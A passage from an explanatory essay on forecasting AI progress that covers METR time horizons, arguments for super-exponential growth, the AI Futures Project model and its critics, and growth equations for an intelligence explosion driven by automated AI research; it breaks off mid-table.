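2. That AI will have an infinite 80% time horizon, because no task that humans can do is too long for it.
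3. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so the trend must become faster than exponential before that date.

A computer already has close to an infinite time horizon for long division, since it gets the right answer however many years the calculation would take a person with a pencil. The AI in the argument would have to do the same for every kind of task.

The first premise may assume the argument's conclusion. If an AI that beats humans at every length of task can't arrive while growth stays exponential, then someone who trusts the exponential can conclude that no such AI will arrive on the current path. The argument gives no reason to reject that conclusion, so the first premise needs independent support. In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project offers some. He thinks humans are far below the limit of coding ability,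 so an AI that is better at every length should eventually exist. That is plausible, but such an AI could be decades away, and growth could stay almost exactly exponential until shortly before it arrives. Lifland grants that this is conceivable, but he expects growth to bend upward earlier because he doubts that the transition would be so abrupt.

The argument also gives less reason to expect AI soon than people tend to assume. Suppose a forecaster thinks a ten-year horizon is enough to automate coding, and extends an exponential to estimate when AI will reach it. Even if some later AI will have an infinite horizon, that doesn't mean AI will reach the ten-year horizon any sooner.

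### Does success keep falling as tasks get longer?

The second premise fails if an AI's success rate keeps falling towards zero as tasks get longer. For example, if an AI completes 99% of year-long tasks and its failures are independent, it will complete a chain of ten such tasks about 90% of the time and a chain of 69 about half the time. Its 50% time horizon would then be about 69 years, which is very long but still finite.

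Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derived the general formula. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and one mistake ruins the task, the number of steps it can complete with probability *s* is

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

The table applies this formula, with *s* at 50%, to two invented models that both start with 90% accuracy per step. Each period, one gains two percentage points and the other halves its error rate.

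| Period | Accuracy, +2 points | Horizon (steps) | Accuracy, errors halved | Horizon (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 7 | 90% | 7 |
| 1 | 92% | 8 | 95% | 14 |
| 2 | 94% | 11 | 97.5% | 27 |
| 3 | 96% | 17 | 98.75% | 55 |
| 4 | 98% | 34 | 99.38% | 111 |
| 5 | 100% | infinite | 99.69% | 221 |

If accuracy rises at a steady rate, the error rate eventually reaches zero and the horizon becomes infinite, but the horizon grows only exponentially if errors halve at regular intervals. So in this simple model, the second premise depends on whether the error rate ever reaches zero. Engineers usually make complex systems more reliable by repeatedly cutting the error rate by some factor, which favours the exponential.

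That picture is too simple, because a model that notices its mistakes can repair them. Sinha and colleagues tested how errors build up by giving models a list of words, each paired with a number, and asking them to look up words and keep a running total. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, was almost perfect on the first turn but fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Its accuracy on each turn declined partly because models made more mistakes when they could see their earlier ones. Models that reason before answering didn't have this problem, and GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. Changes in training can therefore lengthen horizons by far more than you would expect from single-step accuracy. But the task was very easy, and even there no model's error rate reached zero.

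Lifland defends the infinite horizon with a stricter definition of success than METR's. An AI must finish a task as quickly as a typical human at an AI company would, using no more than its proportionate share of computing power. Longer tasks therefore allow more time and computation, so an AI that plans better than we do might find them easier relative to humans. Lifland says such an AI's success rate might rise with task length, fall but level off above 80%, or fall below 80% only at enormous lengths. Only the last possibility gives a finite 80% horizon, and he thinks it is substantially less likely than the other two.

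He supports this with a thought experiment about human coders sped up 100 times, who could make 100 attempts in the time an ordinary person gets for one. If each attempt has a 2% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The extra attempts only help if the coders can tell which one worked. For many long projects, such as choosing a research programme, nobody can tell until much later.

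Humans don't have infinite horizons on METR's tasks either. Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, notes that the people METR paid succeeded at nearly all the four-second tasks but only about half of the one-hour ones. Read literally, that gives skilled professionals a 50% horizon of about an hour. Ho explains that this figure is misleading because many people failed from boredom or lack of the right expertise, and the payment scheme rewarded giving up early. Still, it shows that the measure compares an AI's success rate with a fixed threshold rather than with the human success rate.

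METR measures a task's length by how long successful attempts take, which matters most for very long tasks. Proving Fermat's Last Theorem would count as a task of about seven years, the time Andrew Wiles spent on it, even though generations of good mathematicians had failed. An AI that could do half of all such tasks would outperform any living person with a horizon of about seven years, so it could arrive even if the trend stays a plain exponential. In its original write-up of April 2025, the AI Futures Project conceded a related point, that an infinite horizon might never come if success keeps declining with length. By December the group had moved toward the opposite view.

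### The easier-doublings argument

The other argument is about skills. Lifland's version divides them into specialised knowledge, which decides whether an AI can do a short task, and "long-horizon agency", which covers making and revising plans, breaking a project into parts, and noticing and correcting mistakes. The argument then runs:

1. The longer a task is, the more success depends on long-horizon agency.
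2. These skills carry over from one long task to another much better than specialised knowledge does, so an improvement helps with all long tasks at once.
3. Doubling a long horizon therefore takes less progress than doubling a short one.

Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks might mean learning many unrelated facts, while going from a thousand years to two thousand would mostly mean applying the same planning loop more times. In the range that matters for forecasts, *AI 2027* guessed that going from a week to a year might be about half as hard as going from an hour to a week.

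Unlike the infinite-horizon argument, this one doesn't require any AI to have an infinite horizon, and it could apply well before AI surpasses humans at everything. But the evidence for it is mostly intuition about human work. A computational physicist who blogs as titotal disputed that intuition in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025), arguing that an amateur with tutorials can often finish a week-long coding job, but a year-long one takes someone with years of experience. Language models also learn from examples, and the internet has far more worked examples of short tasks than of long ones. If companies have to train on year-long tasks to get year-long horizons, the later doublings could be harder.

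Success on short tasks predicts success on long ones less well for AI models than for people. A person's performance over a week of work predicts their performance over a year fairly well, which is why employers use work trials, but models can already pass many work trials without being able to do the jobs.

The upward bend may also come late on METR's tasks, because they are self-contained, with a clear goal and a score at the end. An AI that could do a real week of work inside a company, with its vague goals and changing plans, could probably string many such weeks together. But an AI might pass a week-long test task without the skills that would make the next doublings easy, and the bend would then come only once horizons on METR's tasks were several months long. A self-contained task can also be long just because it has many steps, like writing fifty levels of a video game instead of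 five. Doubling the length of such a task requires fewer errors per step but hardly any new planning skill.

The available data don't show later doublings getting easier. On Fithian's flexible curve, the difficulty of tasks longer than 30 minutes rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the time they take humans, so each doubling is about as hard as the one before. This is a weak test of the argument because Lifland expects the effect to become substantial only at task lengths somewhere between weeks and months, and the tasks behind Fithian's curve hardly reach that far.

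### The arithmetic of shrinking doublings

Both arguments leave open how fast the doubling times shrink. The simplest assumption is that each doubling takes *d* times as long as the one before. If the first takes *a* months, then *n* doublings take

$$a + ad + ad^2 + \dots + ad^{\,n-1} = a\,\frac{1-d^{\,n}}{1-d}$$

If *d* is below 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and growth is hyperbolic, with infinitely many doublings in only *a*/(1 − *d*) months. If *d* is 1, growth is exponential. If *d* is above 1, each doubling takes longer than the last and the trend flattens. The table uses a first doubling of four months.

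| *d* | First 3 doublings | First 10 doublings | Infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 9.8 months | 18 months | 20 months |
| 0.9 | 10.8 months | 26 months | 40 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 40 months | never |
| 1.1 | 13.2 months | 64 months | never |

Ten doublings would raise a 16-hour horizon to about eight working years, which would take 40 months on an exponential trend. With *d* at 0.9, the horizon would become infinite in the same 40 months.

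Forecasters would struggle to tell the curves in the table apart early on. The curve with *d* at 0.9 completes three doublings just over a month before the curve with *d* at 1. After 12 months, the horizon would be 10.4 times its starting value with *d* at 0.9 and 8 times with *d* at 1, a difference of about 30%. That is smaller than METR's error bars, which have usually been a factor of two in each direction, and wider for recent models. The two curves take about 17 months to differ by a factor of two.

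Even that requires knowing that the first doubling took four months. Forecasters estimate *a* and *d* from the same few points, and an exponential that doubles every 3.6 months also completes three doublings in 10.8 months. We therefore can't tell from a short run of fast progress whether the trend is curving upward or is just steeper than we thought.

There are good reasons to think *d* is probably below 1, so the straight line is likely an underestimate. It would be a lower bound only if we could also rule out values like 1.1, at which ten doublings take two years longer than the line implies.

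### How the AI Futures Project uses *d*

The AI Futures Project's forecasts depend heavily on this parameter. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the group's model, which has three stages:

- The first ends with an Automated Coder, an AI that can replace an AI company's entire coding staff.
- The second ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, which also matches the best human at choosing and interpreting experiments, a skill the group calls research taste.
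- The third runs to superintelligence, an AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The model uses the parameter *d* in its first stage. It projects effective compute from a company's hardware and from the research that its staff and AI systems do, then converts effective compute into an 80% time horizon using METR's trend. The Automated Coder arrives when the horizon reaches a length the forecaster has chosen. The group runs the model many times with different parameter values to get a range of dates.

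In this model *d* applies to effective compute, not to months. Each doubling of the horizon requires *d* times as many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of growth in effective compute as the one before. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year and the horizon currently doubles every four months, so that a doubling takes a third of an order of magnitude. With *d* at 0.92, the group's median estimate, the horizon becomes infinite after 0.33/0.08, or about 4.2, further orders of magnitude. That takes a little over four years at tenfold a year, but more than eight if effective compute grows half as fast. A shortage of chips or money could therefore delay the infinite horizon even if the trend bends upward in this way.

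The forecast dates depend heavily on *d*. In one published test of the model's default settings, raising *d* from 0.92 to 1 moved superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. With settings chosen to bring superintelligence in 2027, raising *d* from 0.85 to 1 moved it from December 2027 to November 2034. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, found at the end of 2025 that a pure exponential delayed his Automated Coder milestone by five years, to 2034. But when he also assumed that the faster doubling time of recent models, about four months, would last, the exponential reached the milestone in 2030, which suggests that the current growth rate can matter almost as much as whether the trend curves.

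The median of 0.92 is largely a judgment call. Lifland first estimated how hard various stretches of the time-horizon scale would be, then worked out what his answers implied for *d*. Comparing the step from one to four hours with the step from one to four weeks gave a *d* of about 0.93, which makes the longer step roughly two-thirds as hard. Comparing one to four weeks with one to four years gave 0.7, which makes the longer step about a seventh as hard. No single value of *d* matches both. Lifland concluded that the formula bends too early and too little later on, but he found no comparably simple formula that did better. He rejected 0.7 partly because it fits past data badly.

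### A bend in the scale or in AI

The AI Futures Project's best guess is that the ECI will stay on its straight line while the time horizon accelerates. The same sequence of models would then appear to improve steadily on Epoch's chart and ever faster on METR's, because equal gains in ECI would multiply the time horizon by larger factors at the top end of its scale.

This limits what we can learn from either argument about when powerful AI will arrive. Research by AI could bring better models sooner, and a shortage of chips could delay them, but redrawing the scale doesn't change when they arrive. The bend brings the Automated Coder forward in the model because the forecaster fixed the required horizon in advance. If that requirement is right, a curve that reaches it sooner is good evidence that automated coding will come sooner.

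But the required horizon is about as uncertain as *d*. In the original 2025 model, one forecaster required an 80% horizon of ten years for fully automated coding, and another required a month and a half. Starting from 15 minutes, with a first doubling of 4.5 months, the trend reaches those two horizons 28 months apart if *d* is 1, but only about 8 months apart if *d* is 0.9. The disagreement about the required horizon therefore affects the forecast much less when the trend bends strongly. When Kokotajlo tried the pure exponential, he doubted that he should leave the required horizon unchanged, because a different shape of trend also changes what a given horizon means. Lowering the requirement would remove some of the five-year delay that the exponential adds.

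### titotal's critique and the reply

titotal wrote about the model behind *AI 2027*, which came before the one above. It gave 45% weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, with *d* fixed at 0.9 in every simulation. The model starts in 2025 with a 15-minute horizon and a 4.5-month doubling time, so the formula puts the infinite horizon 45 months later. Past that point it gives complex numbers, which mean nothing as lengths of time.

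That date doesn't depend on the starting horizon, since *a*/(1 − *d*) contains only the doubling time and *d*. An AI that started with a horizon of one nanosecond would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one that started at 15 minutes. A Reddit user ran the full simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds and still got a median date of 2035 for superhuman coding. Lifland replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the starting doubling time, because the argument is that doubling gets easier as an AI becomes more capable. By that rule, an AI at 15 nanoseconds would need about 16 years for its next doubling. This makes the curve coherent, but the forecast still depends on two numbers, one of which nobody has measured.

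titotal's most damaging point was about the fit. There were only 11 data points, and titotal fitted two accelerating curves to them, each with three adjustable parameters. One was the *AI 2027* formula, with a best-fitting *d* of about 0.92. On the other, doublings also sped up, but the horizon never became infinite. They matched the past almost equally well. For 2030, one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. So past data can agree with a *d* of 0.92 without giving much reason to believe in it.

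The AI Futures Project agreed that many curves fit the data and said it relies on the conceptual arguments instead. It also paid titotal $500 for finding errors, including a bug in how the code estimated AI's help with research. Fixing that bug made the median date for superhuman coding nine months later. With further corrections from another critic and the group itself, Lifland's median moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and his estimated chance of superhuman coding by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. titotal had also shown that the accelerating curve did badly when extended into the past. After the bug was fixed, that curve did much better and the exponential did worse, though the group admitted this was luck because it hadn't checked before publishing.

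Lifland now thinks the 45% weight given to an accelerating curve was too low. He doesn't base this on the faster growth since 2024. Kokotajlo leaned against reading that growth as the start of the acceleration, because other benchmarks sped up at the same time, including some for which the theory doesn't predict acceleration, and companies had just begun to scale up reinforcement learning.

METR's researchers accept part of the argument but decline to forecast from it. The METR note on the measure's limits says there is a good case for an eventually infinite horizon, but little data on how sharply the trend will bend, and that plausible values of *d* put the first Automated Coder anywhere from 2028 to 2050. One of the original paper's authors said in a comment on *METR: Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* that the paper left out such a forecast because nobody could say, except from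 prior belief, whether each doubling would take 10% or 20% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes four months, the horizon becomes infinite in 40 months at 10% and in 20 months at 20%.

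## How AI research by AI could produce super-exponential growth

If AI takes over AI research, better models could arrive sooner, whatever scale we use to measure them. This feedback loop is a reason to expect acceleration even if both arguments in the previous section are wrong.

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic version of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, usually cited as 1965). He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

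The argument gives a reason to think improvement could continue, but it doesn't establish how fast. Each machine might be only slightly better than the last, or take twice as long to design. If successive machines improved by 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, the total gain would never exceed about 21%. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on how much harder each improvement gets compared with how much more research the improved AI can do.

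### The growth equation

Economists already had an equation for this comparison, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain why growth in technology needs ever more researchers. Let *A* be software efficiency, the amount of AI work that a fixed stock of hardware can do, and let *R* be research input, the amount of research effort at a given time. Then

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

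The left side is the growth rate of *A*, and *c* is a constant. The other two symbols describe how research works:

- λ measures how well parallel effort adds up. Doubling *R* makes progress 2^λ times as fast. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Economists usually put it below 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work.
- β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Each time *A* doubles, the same effort produces growth that is 2^β times slower.

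While humans do the research, *R* grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does all of it on fixed hardware, *R* rises with *A*, because doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Putting *A* in place of *R* gives

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

The returns to research, *r*, are λ/β. If *r* is above 1, the growth rate rises as *A* rises, so progress accelerates. If *r* is 1, growth is exponential, and if *r* is below 1, growth slows down.

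Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. This factor is equivalent to *d* in the previous section, but it comes from a theory of how research works. The table assumes that the first doubling takes four months and that λ is 0.6.

| β | *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | First 10 doublings | Infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.93 | 30 months | 60 months |
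| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 40 months | never |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 1.11 | 67 months | never |

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain the threshold with a simpler model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, efficiency doubles, so the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the later doublings take only 3 and 4.5 papers, they last 1.5 and 1.1 months, and if that pattern continues, efficiency in the model becomes infinite after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases. Progress accelerates when each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the last, because there are twice as many researchers to write them.

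Two forecasters can agree on *r*, the ratio of λ to β, and still disagree about speed, which depends on λ minus β. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, the model reaches infinity after 60 months. Doubling both leaves *r* at 1.2 but shortens that to 31 months.

### Speeding up without exploding

If *r* is below 1 and hardware is fixed, progress eventually slows. But companies keep adding hardware, and while they do, a feedback loop too weak to cause explosive growth can still speed up progress.

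Suppose hardware grows at a steady rate *h* and software efficiency at a rate *g*. Research input is hardware times efficiency, so it grows at *h* + *g*. For *g* to stay constant, the push from extra research, λ(*h* + *g*), has to balance the drag from harder ideas, β*g*. Solving for *g* gives

$$g = h\,\frac{r}{1-r}$$

If better software added nothing to research input, *g* would be *hr*. The loop therefore multiplies the rate of progress by 1/(1 − *r*), which is 2 when *r* is 0.5 and 5 when *r* is 0.8. The formula does not apply at *r* = 1, because no steady rate exists.

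Growth can take years to reach the faster rate, and it accelerates throughout. This example again uses λ = 0.6 and β = 0.75, with hardware growing 3.75-fold a year, the product of the two hardware trends that Genewein and colleagues report. Without the feedback loop, software efficiency would grow about threefold a year, close to its recent pace. With full automation, its growth would climb towards 200-fold a year, and the growth rate would take three and a half years to rise from a fifth of its final value to four-fifths. During that time the data would look much like the start of an explosion, although *r* is only 0.8.

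Progress that fizzles out on fixed hardware can also be fast at first. Forethought gives an example with *r* at 0.7 and a first doubling of one month. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, so the first five take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would become about 30 times better in under a year. Eth and Davidson roughly compare this to the yearly improvement in leading AI systems today from software, chips and spending combined. A company that stopped buying chips at the start of this period might therefore see no slowdown for a year.

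### Estimates of *r*

We can estimate *r* from the past, when humans did the research. If research input and software efficiency both grow at steady rates, the equation makes *r* equal to the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. For example, if efficiency doubles every six months and research input doubles every year, *r* is 2.

Efficiency is easier to measure than research input. For language models, Eth and Davidson cite one estimate that the computation needed to train to a given level halves about every eight months, and another that the cost of running a model of given quality halves about every four months. They use six months for both. With research input, nobody knows exactly whose work counts. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill measured it by counting the different authors who had published in a field. This works only if any contributors they missed grew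 in number at the same rate.

The table shows some of the published estimates collected in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), along with his own. The ranges are 90% intervals for Ho and Whitfill and 95% intervals for the others.

| Estimate | Field | Central *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | training language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
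| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the first range excludes values below 1. The first estimate also measures training efficiency, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently trained models run.

Eth and Davidson started from similar figures and made three large adjustments. Improvements after training, and methods that make models think faster, might double *r*. New abilities, which efficiency figures miss, might double it again. This gave a range of about 1 to 4, which they then halved to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had growing computing power for experiments, and some of the apparent returns to their work may have come from the hardware. These adjustments are judgment calls, and any of them could move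 a typical estimate across the threshold. They concluded that an explosion on fixed hardware was fairly likely, but that nobody could be confident either way.

Even a high *r* does not produce explosive growth until AI does most of the research. Davidson had earlier estimated an *r* of about 7 for computer hardware, which suggests that chips had better returns than software. Yet chips improved only exponentially for decades, because better chips did little to increase the number of people designing them.

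The value of *r* must also fall eventually, because there is a limit to what a fixed set of chips can do. Eth and Davidson doubt that this limit lies just above human ability. Humans are only the first animals to evolve the ability to do science, which is no reason to think they are close to the best possible. The first AI systems able to automate AI research will also probably need far more computation to train than a human brain uses while growing up, which leaves much room for more efficient learning. An explosion could last longer if the limit is further away.

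### How long a takeoff might last

In a 2023 draft report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson had built an earlier model of takeoff based on effective compute. He measured takeoff from AI that could readily do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy to AI that could do all of them as well as a human professional. His best guess was that this step would need 10,000 times more effective compute, which would take 5.7 years if effective compute grew fivefold a year and two years if it grew a hundredfold. He expected growth to be faster than fivefold and thought a hundredfold was possible, partly because AI would by then be speeding up research. In his simulations, AI's contribution to research shortened takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

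For his probabilities, he assumed that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would arrive by 2100. The last column shows the case where that AI needs about 100,000 times less training compute than he expected.

| Takeoff shorter than | Tasks across the economy | AI research tasks only | Economy, with the lower requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| 3 years | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| 10 years | 80% | 70% | 90% |

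Takeoff looks slower when measured by research tasks because the measured period starts earlier. Davidson expected AI to automate research before most other work, so by the time AI could do 20% of the economy's tasks, it would already be doing more than 20% of AI research. He warned that his probabilities were still changing a lot.

A takeoff can also be short without super-exponential growth if the gap in capability is small. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, and tripling a model's size takes roughly ten times the training compute. If a tenfold increase were enough for AI to go from performing 20% of tasks to performing all of them, fivefold yearly growth would provide it in under 18 months.

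In September 2026, Davidson and Eth joined 20 other researchers to publish a much faster estimate. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, calculated that software progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. The other authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. The calculation uses the growth equation and assumes that:

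- AI does all of the research, and the number of effective researchers rises in proportion to *A*.
- Neither data nor computing power for experiments holds progress back.
- λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, the averages of Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields of AI, and both stay constant.
- The first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months, in line with recent progress in training.

With these values, *r* is about 1.39 and each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. Progress becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings, or 17 months. The model must break down at most about two months later, because its equation reaches infinity after 19 months.

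This result depends heavily on λ. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, so they would help each other more than they get in each other's way. Other economic models of the loop cap λ at 1. With *r* still at 1.39, the tenfold speed-up takes 23 months if λ is 1 and 37 months if λ is 0.6. The headline figure could therefore be off by a factor of two even if *r* is right and full automation has already happened.

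The calculation is cautious about where it starts. It begins at today's pace, although full automation would add a huge number of researchers at once. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about ten trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. In one set of tests, models used about half a million tokens on a task of up to eight hours. Dividing the two gives 20 million AI researchers, with a tenfold uncertainty in each direction, compared with the thousands of people that leading companies employ. (This assumes that expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as today's models.)

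We can't simply put those numbers into the growth equation. With λ at 0.6, a thousand times more researchers would immediately make progress 63 times as fast. Eth and Davidson's rough guess was that software efficiency would go from doubling every six months to every month or two, which is only three to six times as fast. Chan and colleagues point out that economists have tested such equations only on growth rates of a few percent a year. Nobody knows how well they describe a sudden thousandfold increase in labour.

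### Time per generation

In the growth equation, gains take effect instantly, so a small improvement in *A* immediately adds researchers. In practice, gains come in steps, each time a company finishes a better model or tool and starts using it. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time it takes to complete one loop the "generation time" and shows that it determines whether growth can approach infinity at a finite date.

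Suppose a system of ability *A* adds *A*² to its ability in each generation. Starting from 1, its ability rises to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. If each generation takes three months, those four steps take a year. Growth is super-exponential, but *A* stays finite at every date because only finitely many generations fit into any finite period. If ability instead grows continuously at a rate of *A*² per generation, it reaches infinity after three months, when the stepwise version has reached 2.

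Growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if successive generations of AI get shorter fast enough for their total length to be finite. In 1985, Ray Solomonoff described such a case, in which AI systems design faster chips and then run on them. If the first doubling of chip speed takes two years, the second takes one, because the designers now think twice as fast. The third takes six months, and the speed becomes infinite after four years. Ord proves that the gains from each generation can stay the same size or shrink, so long as they add up to infinity and the generation times add up to a finite number.

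Ord thinks it is very unlikely that generation times can shrink towards zero. An AI can rewrite the software tools around itself in seconds, but improving how companies train models takes months, and developing new chip-making machinery takes decades. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system. If generation times have a minimum, an explosion could go through four phases:

1. Humans do the research, and growth is exponential.
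2. AI takes over more of the work and generations get shorter, so growth is super-exponential.
3. Generation time reaches its minimum, and growth is exponential again but much faster.
4. Ability approaches some ceiling, and growth levels off.

A hyperbola might fit the second phase very well even if that acceleration does not continue. Ord argues that no measurement over a limited period can settle whether it will. His point about generation times weakens the case for hyperbolic growth much more than the case for super-exponential growth. In either case, a straight line fitted to the first phase would be far too low by the third.

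An infinite time horizon on METR's chart wouldn't be evidence of an explosion. Ord compares the time horizon to the average time a machine runs between failures, which becomes infinite once the machine is perfectly reliable. An AI could be perfectly reliable on the kinds of tasks METR tests and still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

Ord also describes a case in which AI makes research ten times as fast without changing the shape of growth. Each year would then bring a decade of progress at the human pace, and society would have as little time to adjust as it would early in a mild explosion.

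### Two channels

In the basic growth equation, enough weak researchers can substitute for one strong researcher. Tadepalli finds this implausible. He doubts that any number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. He therefore splits progress into capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, which is how much work it can do on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

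An explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster but has to wait for humans to do the rest. If only capability improves, the same chips provide no more AI labour, which has to be spread over more tasks. Efficiency and capability each have their own version of *r*, and whether progress accelerates depends on the lower of the two.

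The efficiency figure, *r*, is the logarithm of annual growth in efficiency divided by the logarithm of annual growth in research staff. Tadepalli pooled four estimates of how quickly the computation needed for the same AI results is falling, giving most weight to the cost of running models, and got efficiency growth of about 2.5-fold a year. Staff at the leading companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. This gives an *r* of 1.07, barely above the threshold.

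For capability, Tadepalli had to turn METR's time horizon into a share of research work, because nobody has a full list of research tasks and which ones AI can do:

1. He starts from the 131-day doubling time for models since 2023 and attributes 46% of the growth to software.
2. He assumes that a model can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer.
3. From the lengths of METR's own tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs humans.
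4. He then adjusts for how far extra work on some tasks can make up for too little on others.

The result is a capability *r* of 3.45. Tadepalli varied all the inputs over 200,000 simulations, and both figures were above 1 in 49% of them. He warns against reading this as a 49% chance of an explosion, because he chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations, and its growth rate was also the largest source of uncertainty. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

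In the efficiency result, *r* is so close to the threshold of 1 that it would fall to 1 if research input grew just 7% faster than Tadepalli assumes. He counts only human staff, so any growth in research done by AI during that period would lower *r*.

The capability result has more room for error in the numbers, but it relies on a stronger assumption. Much AI research lacks the clear goals and automatic scoring of METR's tasks, so a model's horizon on those tasks may be a poor guide to its ability to do research that needs judgment. The two-channel model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments.

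### The precedent from human history

Human population growth is a precedent for such a loop. More people have more ideas, and the resulting technology feeds still more people. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer found that the growth rate of the human population had been roughly proportional to its size over the past million years. This is hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes half as long as the last.

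The pattern broke down in the twentieth century. World population reached one billion in about 1804, two billion in 1927, four billion in 1974 and eight billion in 2022. The first doubling took 123 years and the second took 47, which was faster than the rule implies. The third should have taken about 24 years, but it took 48. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to about two thousand years of population figures and calculated that the population, which is now about 8.3 billion, would become infinite on 13 November 2026.

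In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2026) fitted a model with random shocks to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. In the fitted model, output almost inevitably explodes to infinity, with a median date of 2047. Roodman doesn't take infinite output literally, but he concludes that theory explains accelerating growth more easily than constant growth, and that the world economy may be less stable than the past two centuries suggest.

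The economist Robin Hanson reads the same history as a series of periods, each with close to exponential growth but at a much faster rate than the one before. In his account, the world economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years when people hunted, every 1,000 years when they farmed, and every 15 years after industrialisation. On this reading, history supports a sudden jump to faster exponential growth. Another jump of similar size would leave the economy doubling every few weeks or months.

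A smooth curve is hard to distinguish from a few steps using the available data. Figures for the distant past are rough reconstructions. Most people lived near subsistence until about 1800, so early estimates of output are largely estimates of population. The farming and industrial revolutions provide only two jumps to learn from.

Output per person in the most advanced economies has grown at a steady rate for about 150 years, which looks like strong evidence against acceleration (Davidson 2021, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*). Davidson uses the same theory to explain both the long acceleration before this period and its end. As people became richer, they began to have fewer children, so extra output stopped producing extra people. In the growth equation, *R* stopped rising with *A*, and growth became steady. AI could restore the link, because a richer economy can build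 more chips and run more AI researchers on them.

If Davidson is right, two centuries without an explosion are weak evidence about what would happen once AI can do research. But then we can't test the theory on the period with the best data, and the support for a hyperbola comes mostly from the centuries with the worst data. The clearest lesson from the human case is that a feedback loop can end for reasons that no curve fitted to the earlier data could have predicted. The acceleration ended because families got smaller, and people were still making discoveries quickly when population growth began to slow in the late 1960s.

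## Whether the feedback loop is strong enough

The feedback loop in AI research could also turn out to be weak. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion is possible, but they list four obstacles: researchers need hardware to test ideas, training a large model takes months, some research tasks may be hard to automate, and ideas get harder to find. The growth equation accounts for only the last of these, so an *r* above 1 isn't enough to show that progress would keep accelerating.

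### Experiments need hardware

AI researchers test most ideas by training a model, so a fixed stock of chips limits how many ideas they can test. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs and 90% for experiments. If each test took 1% as much compute as the final runs, the compute for experiments would be enough for about 900 tests, however many researchers OpenAI had.

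The damage depends on whether more thinking can make up for fewer tests. Economists often combine two inputs like this:

$$R = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}E^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

Here *R* is research effort, *L* is research labour, *E* is experiment compute, and *ρ* sets how easily labour and compute can replace each other. In the table, *E* stays at 1 while *L* grows. The values of *ρ* are invented for illustration.

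| Research labour | Effort if labour can replace compute (*ρ* = 0.5) | Effort if it mostly can't (*ρ* = −1) |
|---|---|---|
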